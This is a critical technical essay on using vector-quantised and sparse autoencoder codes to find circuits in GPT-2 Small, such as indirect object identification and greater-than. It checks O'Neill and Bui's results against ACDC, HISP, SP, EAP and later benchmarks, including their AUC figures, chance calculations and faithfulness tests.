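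To find the codes that mattered, he trained a decision tree, which sorts examples with a series of yes-or-no questions. Training picks the questions that best separate the two kinds of example, and the tree's depth is the largest number of questions any example passes through. Of the 200 test prompts, a tree of depth 17 classified 93.5% correctly and a tree of depth two classified 93% correctly, a difference of one prompt.

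Both levels of the short tree used the final layer, so O'Neill concluded that the autoencoder had captured the task with "basically one code". But this tree treated the code numbers as quantities, and might, for example, have split the prompts by whether the final layer's code was above 300. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so such a split groups unrelated codes together. The code that stood out most, number 459, appeared in only a little over 40% of the IOI prompts, so other codes must have covered the rest.

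He then gave the tree a separate yes-or-no input for every combination of layer and code. Suppose that one code appears in the final layer for 40% of the IOI prompts and none of the random texts. Before the split, the 1,000 prompts are evenly mixed, which is an entropy of 1 bit. After it, the 200 prompts with the code are all IOI prompts, with an entropy of 0. The other 800 include 300 IOI prompts, with an entropy of 0.954. The information gain is:

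1 − (0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.954) ≈ 0.24 bits

Adding up a code's gains across the whole tree, weighted by how many examples reach each question, gives the code's importance.

The new tree classified every test prompt correctly at a depth of six. A tree of that depth can contain up to 63 questions, and different branches can use different codes, so it may have used more than the six codes that O'Neill concluded were enough.

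The task was also easier than it looks, because all 15 of Wang and colleagues' sentence templates end in "to" once the answer is removed, while a random text can end in any word. If 3% of the random texts ended in "to", a rule that checked only the last word would be right 98.5% of the time, more often than the short tree.

### What the main code meant

O'Neill next looked at what the important codes decoded to. He placed each one in its layer, filled the remaining layers with random codes, and ran the decoder to get a full set of residual stream vectors. He then used the logit lens, which applies GPT-2's final step to each vector to show what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

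The ten most likely tokens from the final layer were all names. After replacing code 459 with a random code from the negative examples, he concluded that only the last layer's code mattered for the task, and that it meant "We need to predict a name".

This is a reasonable description of the code, but it doesn't explain how the model chooses between John and Mary. The code repeats the prediction, and with random texts that was enough to tell the two groups apart.

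O'Neill also checked whether the different codes in IOI prompts reflected differences in the text. A classifier using a general-purpose text embedding predicted which of six codes a prompt had with 40% accuracy. He considered this only slightly better than chance. It may be no better, because always guessing code 459 would have done about as well if that code was one of the six.

### The repairs

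O'Neill changed four things before the second run, most importantly the negative examples. He replaced the random texts with sentences that had a third name in place of the repeated one. In his example, John and Mary go to the shops, but Charlie gives away the milk. The positive and negative examples now both ended in "to" and called for a name, so the last word and the type of answer could no longer separate them.

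O'Neill's second change was to record the output of each block separately instead of the residual stream. The stream is a running sum, so a code for the stream after layer 12 might reflect something that a much earlier layer added. The documentation page *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* for TransformerLens, the software library he used, shows that this breakdown starts with the token embedding and the position embedding. The outputs of 12 attention blocks and 12 MLP blocks follow, for 26 sites in total. An attention block here means all 12 heads of one layer. Counting from 0, site 18 is attention block 8.

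He also reduced the codebook to 32 codes and, unlike the first time, trained the autoencoder until the loss stopped falling. In an automated search over settings, the commitment weight mattered most, although the final loss hardly changed. He settled on a commitment weight of 1 and a decay of 0.8 for the moving averages, and shrank the vectors to 16 numbers before quantising them.

O'Neill reasoned that a small codebook and a very low loss would force the codes to capture the difference between the two kinds of sentence. This doesn't necessarily follow, because minimising squared error favours codes that capture whatever varies most, which could be the difference between one block's typical output and another's. If each of the 26 sites needed its own code, only six of the 32 would be left to represent differences between prompts. Many sites would then have the same code on every prompt, and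 the tree could not use those sites however much their activations differed.

### The second run

The new tree reached 89% accuracy with a depth of five. This result is more meaningful than the earlier 100%, because the two groups of sentences now differ mainly in whether a name is repeated. The most important site was attention block 8, which is a plausible source of the difference because it contains two of the four S-inhibition heads, 8.6 and 8.10.

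O'Neill then looked at the activations directly. The principal components of attention block 8's output clearly separated the two kinds of sentence, while those of the site just before it and a few others did not. This is good evidence that the block's output depends on whether a name is repeated, and it means we can see the difference without a codebook.

To test whether the block affects the answer, O'Neill used activation patching on eight prompts from TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial on the IOI circuit. The prompts are four sentences, each in two versions that differ in which name is repeated. The average logit difference is 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones, where the other name is repeated. When he copied each attention block's clean output into the corrupted run, block 8 raised the logit difference more than any other.

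The patching confirms that block 8 matters in GPT-2, but it copied the block's whole output, including everything the codes leave out. O'Neill did not swap the code itself. He wrote that he hadn't yet worked out how to isolate the code's effect, and called the evidence that it represents S-inhibition circumstantial.

The patching also tested a different property from the one the tree had learned. The tree separated sentences with a repeated name from sentences without one, whereas both versions in the patching experiment repeat a name and differ only in which name it is. A code that meant "some name is repeated" would help the tree but wouldn't identify the name for the name movers to avoid. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads' effect depends mostly on where the repeated name first appeared. They approximated the logit difference as 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 if the position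 signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and t is defined the same way for the name itself. O'Neill deferred the question of whether any code tracks the order of the names.

O'Neill repeated the patching with third-name sentences as the corrupted prompts, then subtracted the first set of effects from the second. The difference was largest at block 8, which he took as further evidence that this block performs S-inhibition. However, when the third name is Charlie, John and Mary are both reasonable answers, so the logit difference between them should start near zero instead of at −3.55. This makes the subtraction hard to interpret, and O'Neill himself called the measure "a bit hacky".

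### Searching backward through the layers

One important code is not a circuit, so O'Neill used further trees to look for earlier codes that might lead to it. The search works as follows:

1. Train a tree to predict whether a prompt is a positive example, and keep the most important code, such as code 5 at attention block 8.
2. Change the label to whether each prompt has that code at that site. Discard the site and everything after it, and train a new tree on the remaining codes.
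3. Keep the most important code in the new tree and repeat until the search reaches the start of the model.

The result is a chain with one code at each step, so it can't represent two heads working in parallel, which happens at almost every stage of the IOI circuit. Trees also handle duplicates badly, because if two sites carry the same information, a tree may use one and give the other no importance.

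A more basic problem is that each link shows only that an earlier code predicts a later one. For example, attention blocks 3 and 8 might both produce distinctive codes for sentences that begin with "Afterwards", and the search could link them even if block 8 used nothing that block 3 wrote. *Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis* describes a backward search for sparse latents that avoids this problem. When the attention patterns are held fixed, a head's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so researchers can calculate how much each earlier part contributed to a latent.

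### Comparing the chain with the circuit

O'Neill counts six sites in the chain, although his discussion names only five. The table compares those five with the reference circuit.

| Site in the chain | Circuit heads in that block | Where those heads act |
|---|---|---|
| Attention block 8 | 8.6, 8.10 (S-inhibition) | last token |
| Attention block 7 | 7.3, 7.9 (S-inhibition) | last token |
| Attention block 3 | 3.0 (duplicate token) | second mention of the repeated name |
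| Attention block 2 | 2.2 (previous token) | token after the first mention |
| Token embedding | none | – |

He considered this a promising match, with some induction heads and the backup name movers missing. But the chain also lacks the name movers, which copy the answer into the output. The search started at block 8 and only moved backward, so it could not have found them or any other heads in layers 9 to 11, which contain half of the circuit's 26 heads.

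The matches at blocks 2 and 3 are also doubtful, because O'Neill recorded activations only at the last token, and heads 2.2 and 3.0 act earlier in the sentence. The reference circuit gives no role to the vectors that blocks 2 and 3 write at the last token. The tutorial's patching results also showed early attention blocks mattering at the second mention and later ones at the last token. O'Neill suggested that attention block 4, which the tree also ranked highly, might detect whether the second name is a repeat, but he couldn't confirm that from his activations either.

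The embedding should not count as a match. O'Neill linked it to the duplicate token heads in layer 0, but those heads are in attention block 0, a separate site. The last token is always "to", so its embedding is the same for every prompt and can't predict anything. It may have appeared in the chain because of how the search ends. In O'Neill's outline of a later version, the search stops only when it reaches the first site. If the earlier version had the same rule, every chain would end at the embedding. When no remaining input is useful, all the importances are zero, and a typical program would choose the first site in the list.

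### How likely is the match by chance?

O'Neill estimated that six random picks would all land on correct blocks only 0.0208% of the time. He assumed that 8 of the model's 24 blocks contain circuit heads:

C(8, 6) / C(24, 6) = 28 / 134,596 ≈ 0.0208%

He warned that the calculation relied on extreme simplifications. The arithmetic is right, but it uses the wrong number of correct blocks. The reference circuit has heads in 11 of the 12 attention layers, all except layer 1. The next table shows how the probability changes when we correct this and then the other assumptions.

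| Assumptions | Chance that every pick is correct |
|---|---|
| 6 picks from 24 blocks, 8 correct | 0.02% |
| 6 picks from 24 blocks, 11 correct | 0.34% |
| 6 picks from 12 attention blocks, 11 correct | 50% |
| 5 picks from 12 attention blocks, 11 correct | 58% |

The last row excludes the embedding. The large jump is between the second and third rows, so the result seems surprising almost entirely because the search picked no MLP blocks. Six blocks chosen at random would all be attention blocks only 0.69% of the time.

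But a search for useful codes would favour attention blocks even if it hadn't identified the circuit, because only heads move information between tokens, and the last token has no information about the names until an attention block brings it there. The absence of MLP blocks from the reference circuit isn't an independent finding either, because Wang and colleagues deliberately limited their search to heads. O'Neill's tree did give some importance to an MLP block, as he lists site 19, the output of MLP block 8, among the other important sites.

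A fairer standard is to count a block as a match only if it contains circuit heads that act at the last token, which limits the correct blocks to 7 through 11. By this standard, two of the four attention blocks in the table match. The search started at block 8, so the only other match it could have found was block 7. Three random picks from the eight earlier attention blocks would include block 7 37.5% of the time.

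The first pick, block 8, is the most convincing part of the result, and the rest of the chain adds little to it. A random choice among the 24 blocks would pick one of the two S-inhibition layers one time in 12, and the principal components and the patching both support block 8.

Even a perfect match between layers would be weak evidence that a method had found a circuit made of heads. A method that returned all 12 attention blocks would include all 26 circuit heads, along with 118 others. Comparing layers can show whether a method has located the right part of the model, but finding the circuit means picking out the right heads.

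### The same search on raw activations

O'Neill also ran the backward search without the autoencoder. He joined all of a prompt's vectors into one list and let the trees split on individual numbers. The first tree predicted whether the prompt was a positive example, and each later tree predicted the value of the number that the search had just selected. The resulting chain was quite different and matched the published circuit less well, although the same coordinates came up in several layers. O'Neill suggested that the codes might expose information that a tree can't easily extract from the raw activations.

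This is the post's only comparison between the codes and a simpler alternative, and it has two problems. The first is a probable error in the search. In O'Neill's outline of the program, the first pass skips the step that changes the target, so the second tree predicts the original label again and the first two picks have no link between them. If the real program did the same, the two chains might differ partly for this reason.

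Trees are also badly suited to raw activations, because they split on one coordinate at a time, while a feature is usually a direction spread across many coordinates. With 26 sites, the trees would have had 19,968 numbers to choose from and only 1,000 prompts, so some numbers would fit the labels by luck. A better comparison would be to train a linear probe on each site's activations and rank the sites by accuracy. O'Neill saw clear separation in block 8's principal components, which suggests that a probe would do well there, perhaps better than the tree's 89%.

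### In what sense is the method unsupervised?

O'Neill emphasised that his method found much of the circuit without supervision. This is true of the autoencoder's training, which used only activations and reconstruction error. No step of the search used the list of circuit heads either.

The trees, however, were supervised. Each needed a label for every prompt, and the first labels recorded whether the prompt was an IOI sentence. The choice of training data was a less obvious form of supervision. O'Neill picked third-name sentences so that the autoencoder would use codes to distinguish them from the IOI sentences. With only 32 codes, an autoencoder trained on ordinary text would have been unlikely to do that. He also made his repairs after seeing the first results, on a task whose circuit he already knew. A stricter test would fix every setting in advance and apply the method to a different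 task. O'Neill listed comparing years and completing docstrings among his next steps.

Anyone looking for the circuit behind a behaviour has to specify the behaviour somehow, so supervision isn't a flaw in itself. But claiming to have found a circuit without supervision suggests that the method could reveal behaviours nobody had thought to look for, which this experiment didn't test. Some later work uses labels openly. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system for detecting and editing harmful text that trains its codebook as Garg and colleagues did, but adds a loss that pushes harmful and safe responses towards different groups of codes.

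### Objections and replies

One commenter on the post said the high accuracies were hard to judge without comparable results from a simple baseline or a sparse autoencoder. The commenter also asked for a test on different data, since 100% accuracy suggested the test prompts closely resembled the training prompts.

O'Neill agreed that he needed to measure how many circuit components the method finds and how many of its picks are wrong. He denied that the method was overfitting, because the autoencoder never saw the labels and the training and test errors were similar. He argued that if the codes that separate the two groups also match the circuit, that is a fortunate result. The commenter accepted that this wasn't overfitting in the technical sense, but said that the training and test prompts were too similar to measure generalisation, and that other papers had the same problem.

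The commenter is right about the accuracy figures. The IOI prompts come from 15 templates, with the two names in either order, so 500 prompts contain each template about 33 times. Nearly every test prompt therefore has the same wording as many training prompts, apart from the names, places and objects. Holding out several templates would be an easy way to check whether the codes respond to the repeated name or to particular wordings. O'Neill's argument is stronger for the circuit itself, because a match with heads that other researchers found by patching would be independent evidence, but only if it were closer than chance.

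The commenter also thought quantised autoencoders scaled better, because sparse ones are so large. O'Neill replied that a sparse autoencoder can have fewer latents than the activation has dimensions, and that a small number seemed to work better for finding circuits because it kept the latents general. He was already applying this to individual heads. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) replaced the VQ-VAE with sparse autoencoders whose latents they turned into discrete codes.

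## Scoring codes against published circuits

O'Neill's layer-level search could not show which of the 12 heads in an attention block mattered. O'Neill and Bui therefore encoded each head separately. They also dropped the decision trees and ranked heads by how many of their codes appear only when the model performs the task.

### From head outputs to a ranking

For each task, O'Neill and Bui wrote 250 positive and 250 negative examples. They ran GPT-2 Small on each one, recorded what each of the 144 heads adds to the residual stream, and averaged this over all token positions. This gives 144 vectors of 768 numbers for each example.

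They trained one L1 autoencoder, shared by all the heads, on 1,440 vectors from ten examples. It had 200 latents, fewer than the number of dimensions in each vector, because they wanted to compress the activations rather than split them into many fine features. A head's code on an example is the index of its most active latent.

A head's score is the share of its codes that occur only on positive examples:

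score = (codes used only on positives) / (all codes used)

If a head uses codes 3, 7 and 9 on the positive examples and only code 3 on the negative ones, it scores 2/3, because two of the three codes occur only on positive examples.

The score ignores how often each code occurs. This head might use code 3 on 248 of the 250 positive examples and codes 7 and 9 on one each, so its code would rarely distinguish the two groups. Another head might use code 5 on every positive example and code 8 on every negative one, which separates the groups perfectly but scores only 1/2.

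Rare codes can also inflate the score of any head whose output varies a lot. If a code occurs on only one example, that example has an even chance of being positive. A head with 40 such codes would have about 20 that occur only on positives, even if the head had nothing to do with the task. Repeating the count with shuffled labels would show how much of a head's score arises this way.

O'Neill and Bui also tried the count of positive-only codes without dividing by the total. Dividing gave slightly worse results for indirect objects and docstrings and slightly better ones for comparing years.

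### Counting pairs of codes

The other version of the method scores heads in pairs. Suppose that on positive examples, head A has code 3 when head B has code 1, and code 7 when B has code 2. On negative examples, A has code 3 when B has code 2, and code 7 when B has code 1. Neither head has a code that occurs only on positives, so both score zero on their own. But the pairs (3, 1) and (7, 2) occur only on positives. If each of the 250 positive examples contains one of these pairs, the two heads get a joint count of 250.

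The 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. O'Neill and Bui rank the pairs by this count, keep the top half, and score each head by the number of remaining pairs it belongs to. If they kept all the pairs, every head would score 143 and the heads could not be ranked. They call this edge-level identification, where an edge is a connection between two components, but the result is still a ranking of heads.

### What the softmax does

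In both versions, a softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, and heads above a threshold count as part of the circuit. The softmax keeps the heads in the same order, so it doesn't affect any measure that depends only on their ranking.

The effect of a threshold depends on the number of heads in the model. If all heads had equal scores, each would get 1/144, or about 0.007, in GPT-2 Small, but 1/32, or about 0.031, in a model with 32 heads. A threshold of 0.01 would then select no heads in GPT-2 Small and all of them in the smaller model.

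The best thresholds were 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for indirect objects, 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ for comparing years, and 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ for docstrings, which used a smaller model. O'Neill and Bui took the similarity of the first two as a sign that one threshold might work for any circuit, though the docstring threshold is more than 60 million times larger than either.

Values this small can only come from the plain counts, because shares between 0 and 1 would put all 144 heads above 0.0025. Each additional code multiplies a head's value by e, about 2.72, so the IOI threshold selects heads within about 35 positive-only codes of the top head, and the docstring threshold selects those within about 16.

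### The greater-than and docstring circuits

Besides indirect object identification, O'Neill and Bui used two other tasks with published circuits. One comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), in which GPT-2 Small completed sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a valid ending. On average, the total probability of the valid endings exceeded that of the invalid ones by 81.7 percentage points.

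Their main circuit has seven heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLP blocks of layers 8 to 11. When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received "01", the margin was still 72.7 points. The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the last position. The MLP blocks, especially those in layers 9 and 10, then raise the probability of later years. A method that scores only heads therefore cannot find the part of the circuit that makes the comparison. O'Neill and Bui's answer key for this task lists nine heads.

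The docstring circuit, which Heimersheim and Janiak published in 2023, comes from a different model, one with four layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. The prompt is a Python function with arguments such as "state", "size" and "shape", followed by a docstring that describes the first two. The model should name "shape" next.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lists the circuit's heads as 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6, plus three more that Heimersheim and Janiak found helpful. The full model gets only 60% to 65% of these prompts right, so for some prompts there is no correct behaviour to explain.

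### Rival methods

O'Neill and Bui compared their method with three others that intervene on the model or use its gradients. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, ACDC, and adapted the other two from earlier work on pruning and probing.

ACDC starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the activation passing through with its value from a corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. On the greater-than task, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68 by hand.

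Head importance score for pruning (HISP) uses the gradient to estimate how much the performance measure would change if a head's activation were replaced with its value from a corrupted prompt. It then keeps the heads with the largest estimates.

Subnetwork probing (SP) learns a number between 0 and 1 for each component that sets the mix of its clean and corrupted activations. Training rewards predictions close to the original model's and penalises keeping many components. After training, SP rounds each number to 0 or 1.

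All three need a measure of how much the output has changed, and the choice of measure can greatly affect the result. O'Neill and Bui's method needs no such measure, which they consider a fundamental advantage.

### Measuring recovery

Precision is the share of selected heads that belong to the reference circuit, and recall is the share of reference heads that the method selects. Accuracy would be misleading because selecting no heads would still classify 135 of the 144 heads correctly on the greater-than task.

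Both measures depend on the threshold. To avoid choosing a single threshold, researchers plot the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the true-positive rate (recall) against the false-positive rate (the share of non-circuit heads selected) at every threshold. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen circuit head ranks above a randomly chosen non-circuit head. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

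When the circuit is small, a method can have a high AUC but low precision. Suppose a method ranks 20 irrelevant heads first and the nine greater-than heads immediately after them. Each circuit head outranks 115 of the 135 other heads, so the AUC is 0.85. But the top 20 heads include none from the circuit, and selecting enough heads to include the whole circuit gives a precision of 9/29, or 31%.

### Results on the three tasks

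The table gives the AUC for each method. For the other methods, it shows the better of the two results from replacing activations with corrupted values and with zeros. The last two columns are for O'Neill and Bui's codes, first with the same settings for every task and then with settings tuned to each task.

| Task and level | ACDC | HISP | SP | Codes, fixed settings | Codes, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
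| IOI, heads | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.854 |
| Greater-than, heads | 0.783 | 0.631 | 0.811 | 0.832 | 0.821 |
| Docstring, heads | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.941 | 0.915 | 0.945 |
| IOI, edges | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 | 0.840 | 0.863 |
| Greater-than, edges | 0.491 | 0.706 | 0.812 | 0.856 | 0.963 |
| Docstring, edges | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.942 | 0.914 | 0.974 |

O'Neill and Bui report that their method did best on everything except docstring edges, where ACDC did better. With fixed settings, ACDC and SP also beat their method on docstring heads, and SP beat it on docstring edges. With tuned settings, their method ranks first in all six rows, but the tuning selected the settings with the highest AUC, which can't be calculated without already knowing the published circuit.

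Some of the codes' other leads are small. On greater-than heads, the codes score 0.021 higher than SP, but their score had a standard deviation of 0.058 between runs. On IOI edges, they score 0.004 higher than HISP. Their clearest advantage at the head level is on IOI, where they score 0.056 higher than SP, with a standard deviation of 0.016.

The results in the edge rows also come from different tasks. Conmy and colleagues scored whether each connection belonged to the circuit, and they counted 1,041 connections in the IOI circuit. The pair-counting method ranks heads, which is easier.

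The competing methods' figures also depend on how performance was measured. They come from runs that used task-specific measures such as the logit difference. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC recovered the IOI circuit less well with the logit difference than with a measure of the change in all the predicted probabilities. With that second measure, ACDC beat both SP and HISP on IOI and greater-than.

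The codes picked out both negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, and the previous token head 2.2. ACDC missed the negative heads when it used the logit difference, and otherwise found them only at very low thresholds that also let in many irrelevant components. This makes sense because a method that looks for heads that help the model will tend to discard heads that lower the correct answer's score, whereas a head can have distinctive codes whether it raises or lowers that score.

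### Running time and settings

On GPT-2 Small, the whole process took under 3 seconds, compared with several hours for ACDC on IOI. On GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, it took under 45 seconds. But edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of patching every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass, is similarly fast. Avoiding interventions therefore saves much less time compared with EAP than with ACDC.

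O'Neill and Bui trained 100 autoencoders that varied in number of latents and sparsity penalty. The AUC barely changed for IOI and docstrings and varied somewhat more for greater-than. More surprisingly, training the autoencoder on more than about ten examples worsened the results on both GPT-2 tasks. Counting the codes needed about ten examples of each kind for IOI and docstrings, but all 500 for greater-than, perhaps because the start year can take so many values.

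If more training data makes the ranking worse, it is unclear how much the autoencoder's training contributes. An autoencoder with random weights would be a useful control, since it would also assign different codes to sufficiently different vectors.

O'Neill and Bui also tested a simpler method with no autoencoder. For each head, they subtracted the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones and measured the length of the difference. With ten examples, this method did worse than the codes on all three tasks. With about 500, its AUC rose to between 0.80 and 0.85 for IOI and greater-than, close to the codes' 0.853 and 0.832. On docstrings, it got worse with more examples, so they consider it unreliable. Still, on the two GPT-2 tasks, the autoencoder's main benefit seems to be that it needs fewer examples, and examples are easy to generate from templates.

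### Does a distinctive code mean that the model uses the head?

A head whose codes reliably differ between positive and negative examples carries information about the difference, but the model may ignore that information.

Irrelevant heads can easily pick up the signal that a name is repeated. Once an early head has written this signal to the residual stream, every later head reads a slightly different stream, and its output may change even if no later component uses that output. The same effect could explain some of the greater-than results. The codes selected several heads in layers 10 and 11 that are not in the reference circuit, and O'Neill and Bui leave open whether these heads do anything useful. Patching them one at a time would help answer that question.

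The method can also miss heads that are necessary for the task. A head that performs the same function on positive and negative examples will have the same codes on both. For example, a head that identifies names in general might be essential to IOI, but its output would probably change little when a third name replaces the repeated one.

### Averaging and the choice of negatives

Averaging over positions makes both problems worse. It dilutes the output of heads that act at a single position, such as duplicate token head 3.0, which acts at the second mention of the repeated name. The negative example has a different name at that position, so the output of any head that depends on the current token will differ there, whether or not the head detects repetition. Separate codes for each position would avoid the dilution and show where each head acts.

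The choice of negative examples matters just as much. For greater-than, O'Neill and Bui tried five kinds:

- an end year in an earlier century, as in "from the year 1523 to the year 14"
- a start year ending in "01", as in Hanna and colleagues' experiments
- random letters in place of the last two digits of the start year
- sentences unrelated to the task
- sentences of the same form as the positives, with different years

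The earlier century worked best and became the standard choice. Unrelated sentences did considerably worse, and adding random web text to the IOI training data also lowered the AUC. O'Neill and Bui suggest that the autoencoder then has to use codes for unrelated differences.

They could compare these sets of negatives only because they had the reference circuit. For a behaviour that nobody has studied, a researcher would have to guess which negatives to use. The method was supposed to be easier to apply because it doesn't need a measure of performance, but having to choose negatives brings back much of the difficulty.

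In the positive examples, the last token repeats the century of the start year. The earlier century in the negative examples removes this repetition, so a head that only detected the repetition, without comparing years, would also have distinctive codes. When O'Neill and Bui trained a separate autoencoder on greater-than prompts, its latents separated the centuries almost perfectly but the years much less clearly, although the task depends on the years.

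### How good are the answer keys?

A mismatch with the reference circuit can come from an error in the reference. The codes did not select heads 0.2 and 0.4 in the docstring model, which counts as two errors out of eight. But Conmy and colleagues had already concluded, from several automated methods and manual inspection, that these heads do not matter on the docstring prompts.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* also found a different docstring circuit, with nine heads, only five of which are among the original eight. With all other heads ablated, the model predicted the right argument 57% of the time, compared with 54% for the original circuit and 66% for the version with three extra heads. By this measure, the original circuit is not the only reasonable answer, and others score higher.

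Conmy and colleagues warn that published circuits probably include unnecessary connections and leave out more important ones. The IOI circuit's arbitrary threshold for backup heads and poor match with the model's errors suggest that it has similar problems. An AUC of 0.85 therefore measures how well a new method agrees with earlier researchers, and the new method may be right in some of the cases where they disagree.

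### Overlap and faithfulness

Another way to judge a circuit is to see whether it reproduces the model's behaviour. If m is a measure of performance, the circuit's faithfulness is:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(no heads)) / (m(full model) − m(no heads))

Here "no heads" means that every head has its corrupted activation. O'Neill and Bui chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score against the reference, then corrupted all the heads outside the resulting circuit. The next table shows the results. For the greater-than task, the margin is the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid years.

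| Heads left intact | IOI: number | IOI: logit difference | Greater-than: number | Greater-than: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full model | 144 | 3.55 | 144 | 77.0% |
| reference circuit | 26 | 4.11 | 9 | 71.3% |
| circuit from codes | 40 | 3.62 | 29 | 76.5% |
| random heads outside that circuit | 40 | −2.23 | 29 | −37.9% |
| none | 0 | −3.55 | 0 | −40.3% |

For IOI, the circuit from the codes has a faithfulness of (3.62 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55), or 1.01, so it performs almost identically to the full model. But it has 40 heads and the reference circuit has only 26, so its precision is at most 26/40, or 65%. For greater-than, the limit is 9/29, or 31%.

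A circuit can score well on faithfulness but poorly on overlap, because adding harmless heads reduces precision but not faithfulness. The full model, for example, has a faithfulness of exactly 1. A circuit can also match most of the reference and still perform poorly. Hanna and colleagues found that greater-than circuits of a similar size performed very poorly if they contained none of the original MLP blocks, whichever heads they had.

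O'Neill and Bui's test could not detect this second kind of failure because it left the MLP blocks running, and these could still compare the years as long as the selected heads passed on the start year. The random baseline was also easy to beat, since it excluded every head the codes had selected. Performance rose quickly as heads were added in order of their scores, matching or beating EAP at every threshold. This result is more convincing, and the comparison doesn't depend on the published circuit. It supports the ranking as a whole but doesn't show that each of the 40 heads is needed.

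### Are circuits consistent and specific?

Even a faithful circuit might be of little help in understanding a particular task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits stay the same across examples of a task and whether they differ between tasks. They studied six tasks, including IOI, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

For each example, they used a refined version of EAP to select a circuit consisting of the 10% of components with the largest estimated effect. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples. The task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit when the components were heads and whole MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were single MLP neurons.

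A circuit is specific to its task if ablating it damages that task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points. For circuits made of neurons, it was 29.4 points. The heads and MLP blocks were therefore mostly shared between tasks, though they were consistent across examples. The neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next.

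Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with latents from Gemma Scope. The results resembled those for neurons. On average, a task's circuit covered 17.3% of the latents in each example's circuit, compared with 9.4% for neurons. Both kinds of circuit were about equally specific, although the latent circuits had about a tenth as many units.

On the IOI task, a circuit shared across examples can miss the important step. Ablating the 256 latents that recurred in at least half of the examples left the model's accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top latents instead reduced the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between examples. A search for codes that appear on most IOI prompts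 could therefore miss the ones that select the name.

The choice of discovery method mattered too. Li and Subramani compared the circuits that two gradient-based methods found for the same task, dividing the number of components the circuits shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The average overlap was 0.23, compared with 0.56 between the circuits that their main method found for two different tasks. A circuit found by one method may therefore be a poor standard for judging another method.

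These findings apply less directly to the IOI reference circuit, which Wang and colleagues found by path patching and which contains only heads. Much of the sharing came from MLP blocks, which made up 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B. O'Neill and Bui's closely matched negatives should also help exclude general-purpose heads, which would behave similarly on positive and negative examples. Ablating the selected heads on other tasks would directly test whether they are specific to the original task.

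### Agreement between methods in TinySQL

In *TinySQL*, Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) compared circuits from sparse autoencoders with circuits from EAP. They trained small models to turn English requests into database queries. To get a circuit from an autoencoder, they chose the latents that best accounted for the model's output, then selected the heads and neurons with the most weight in those latents.

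Their main model has two layers with 16 heads each. The next table gives the overlap in the first layer.

| Training queries | Test queries | Autoencoder and EAP | Random and EAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| basic | basic | 87.5% | 52.6% |
| with aggregation | basic | 70% | 74.9% |
| with aggregation | with ordering | 70% | 54.8% |
| with aggregation | with aggregation | 50% | 36.2% |

The overlap between the two methods is lower than random in the second row, although Harrasse and colleagues describe it as consistently higher. EAP selected 12 of the 16 heads in that row, so a random choice would agree with it about 75% of the time.

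The last row is also doubtful. Each method selected ten of the 16 heads, and the two sets shared five. Two random sets of ten would share 6.25 heads on average, or 62.5%, so the reported 36.2% seems to come from a different kind of random choice. When circuits include most of a layer, even a high overlap is weak evidence that two methods have found the same thing.

### Models with a known circuit

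Researchers can avoid unreliable answer keys by building the circuit themselves. O'Neill and Bui used tracr, a program that converts short, readable programs into transformer weights, to make four models, which reverse a list, sort it, sort it by frequency, and count how often a token has appeared. Their method achieved an AUC of 1 on all four.

The test was very easy, however. These models perform only one task, so no prompt can switch the circuit off. To create negative examples, O'Neill and Bui set the activations of the circuit's parts to zero and added noise to the inactive parts. As a result, the circuit's parts varied on positive examples and stayed constant on negative ones, while the other parts did the opposite. This is the pattern the method is designed to detect, and they acknowledge that good performance was to be expected.

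A harder test uses InterpBench, a set of 86 transformers trained to contain known circuits. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests CircuitLasso on 17 InterpBench tasks, including a version of IOI. Like the head codes, CircuitLasso uses recorded activations without intervening on the model. It predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components, using a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and treats the remaining coefficients as connections.

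The standard measure of error is the number of connections that must change to turn the discovered circuit into the true one. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16, compared with 3.61 for EAP and 2.98 for its refined version. It took 16 seconds per task, while the other two took 34 and 49. About four fifths of CircuitLasso's errors were missed connections rather than false ones. So observation alone can recover known circuits about as well as gradient-based estimates, at least in small models of this kind. The result doesn't cover head codes, which nobody has reported testing on InterpBench.

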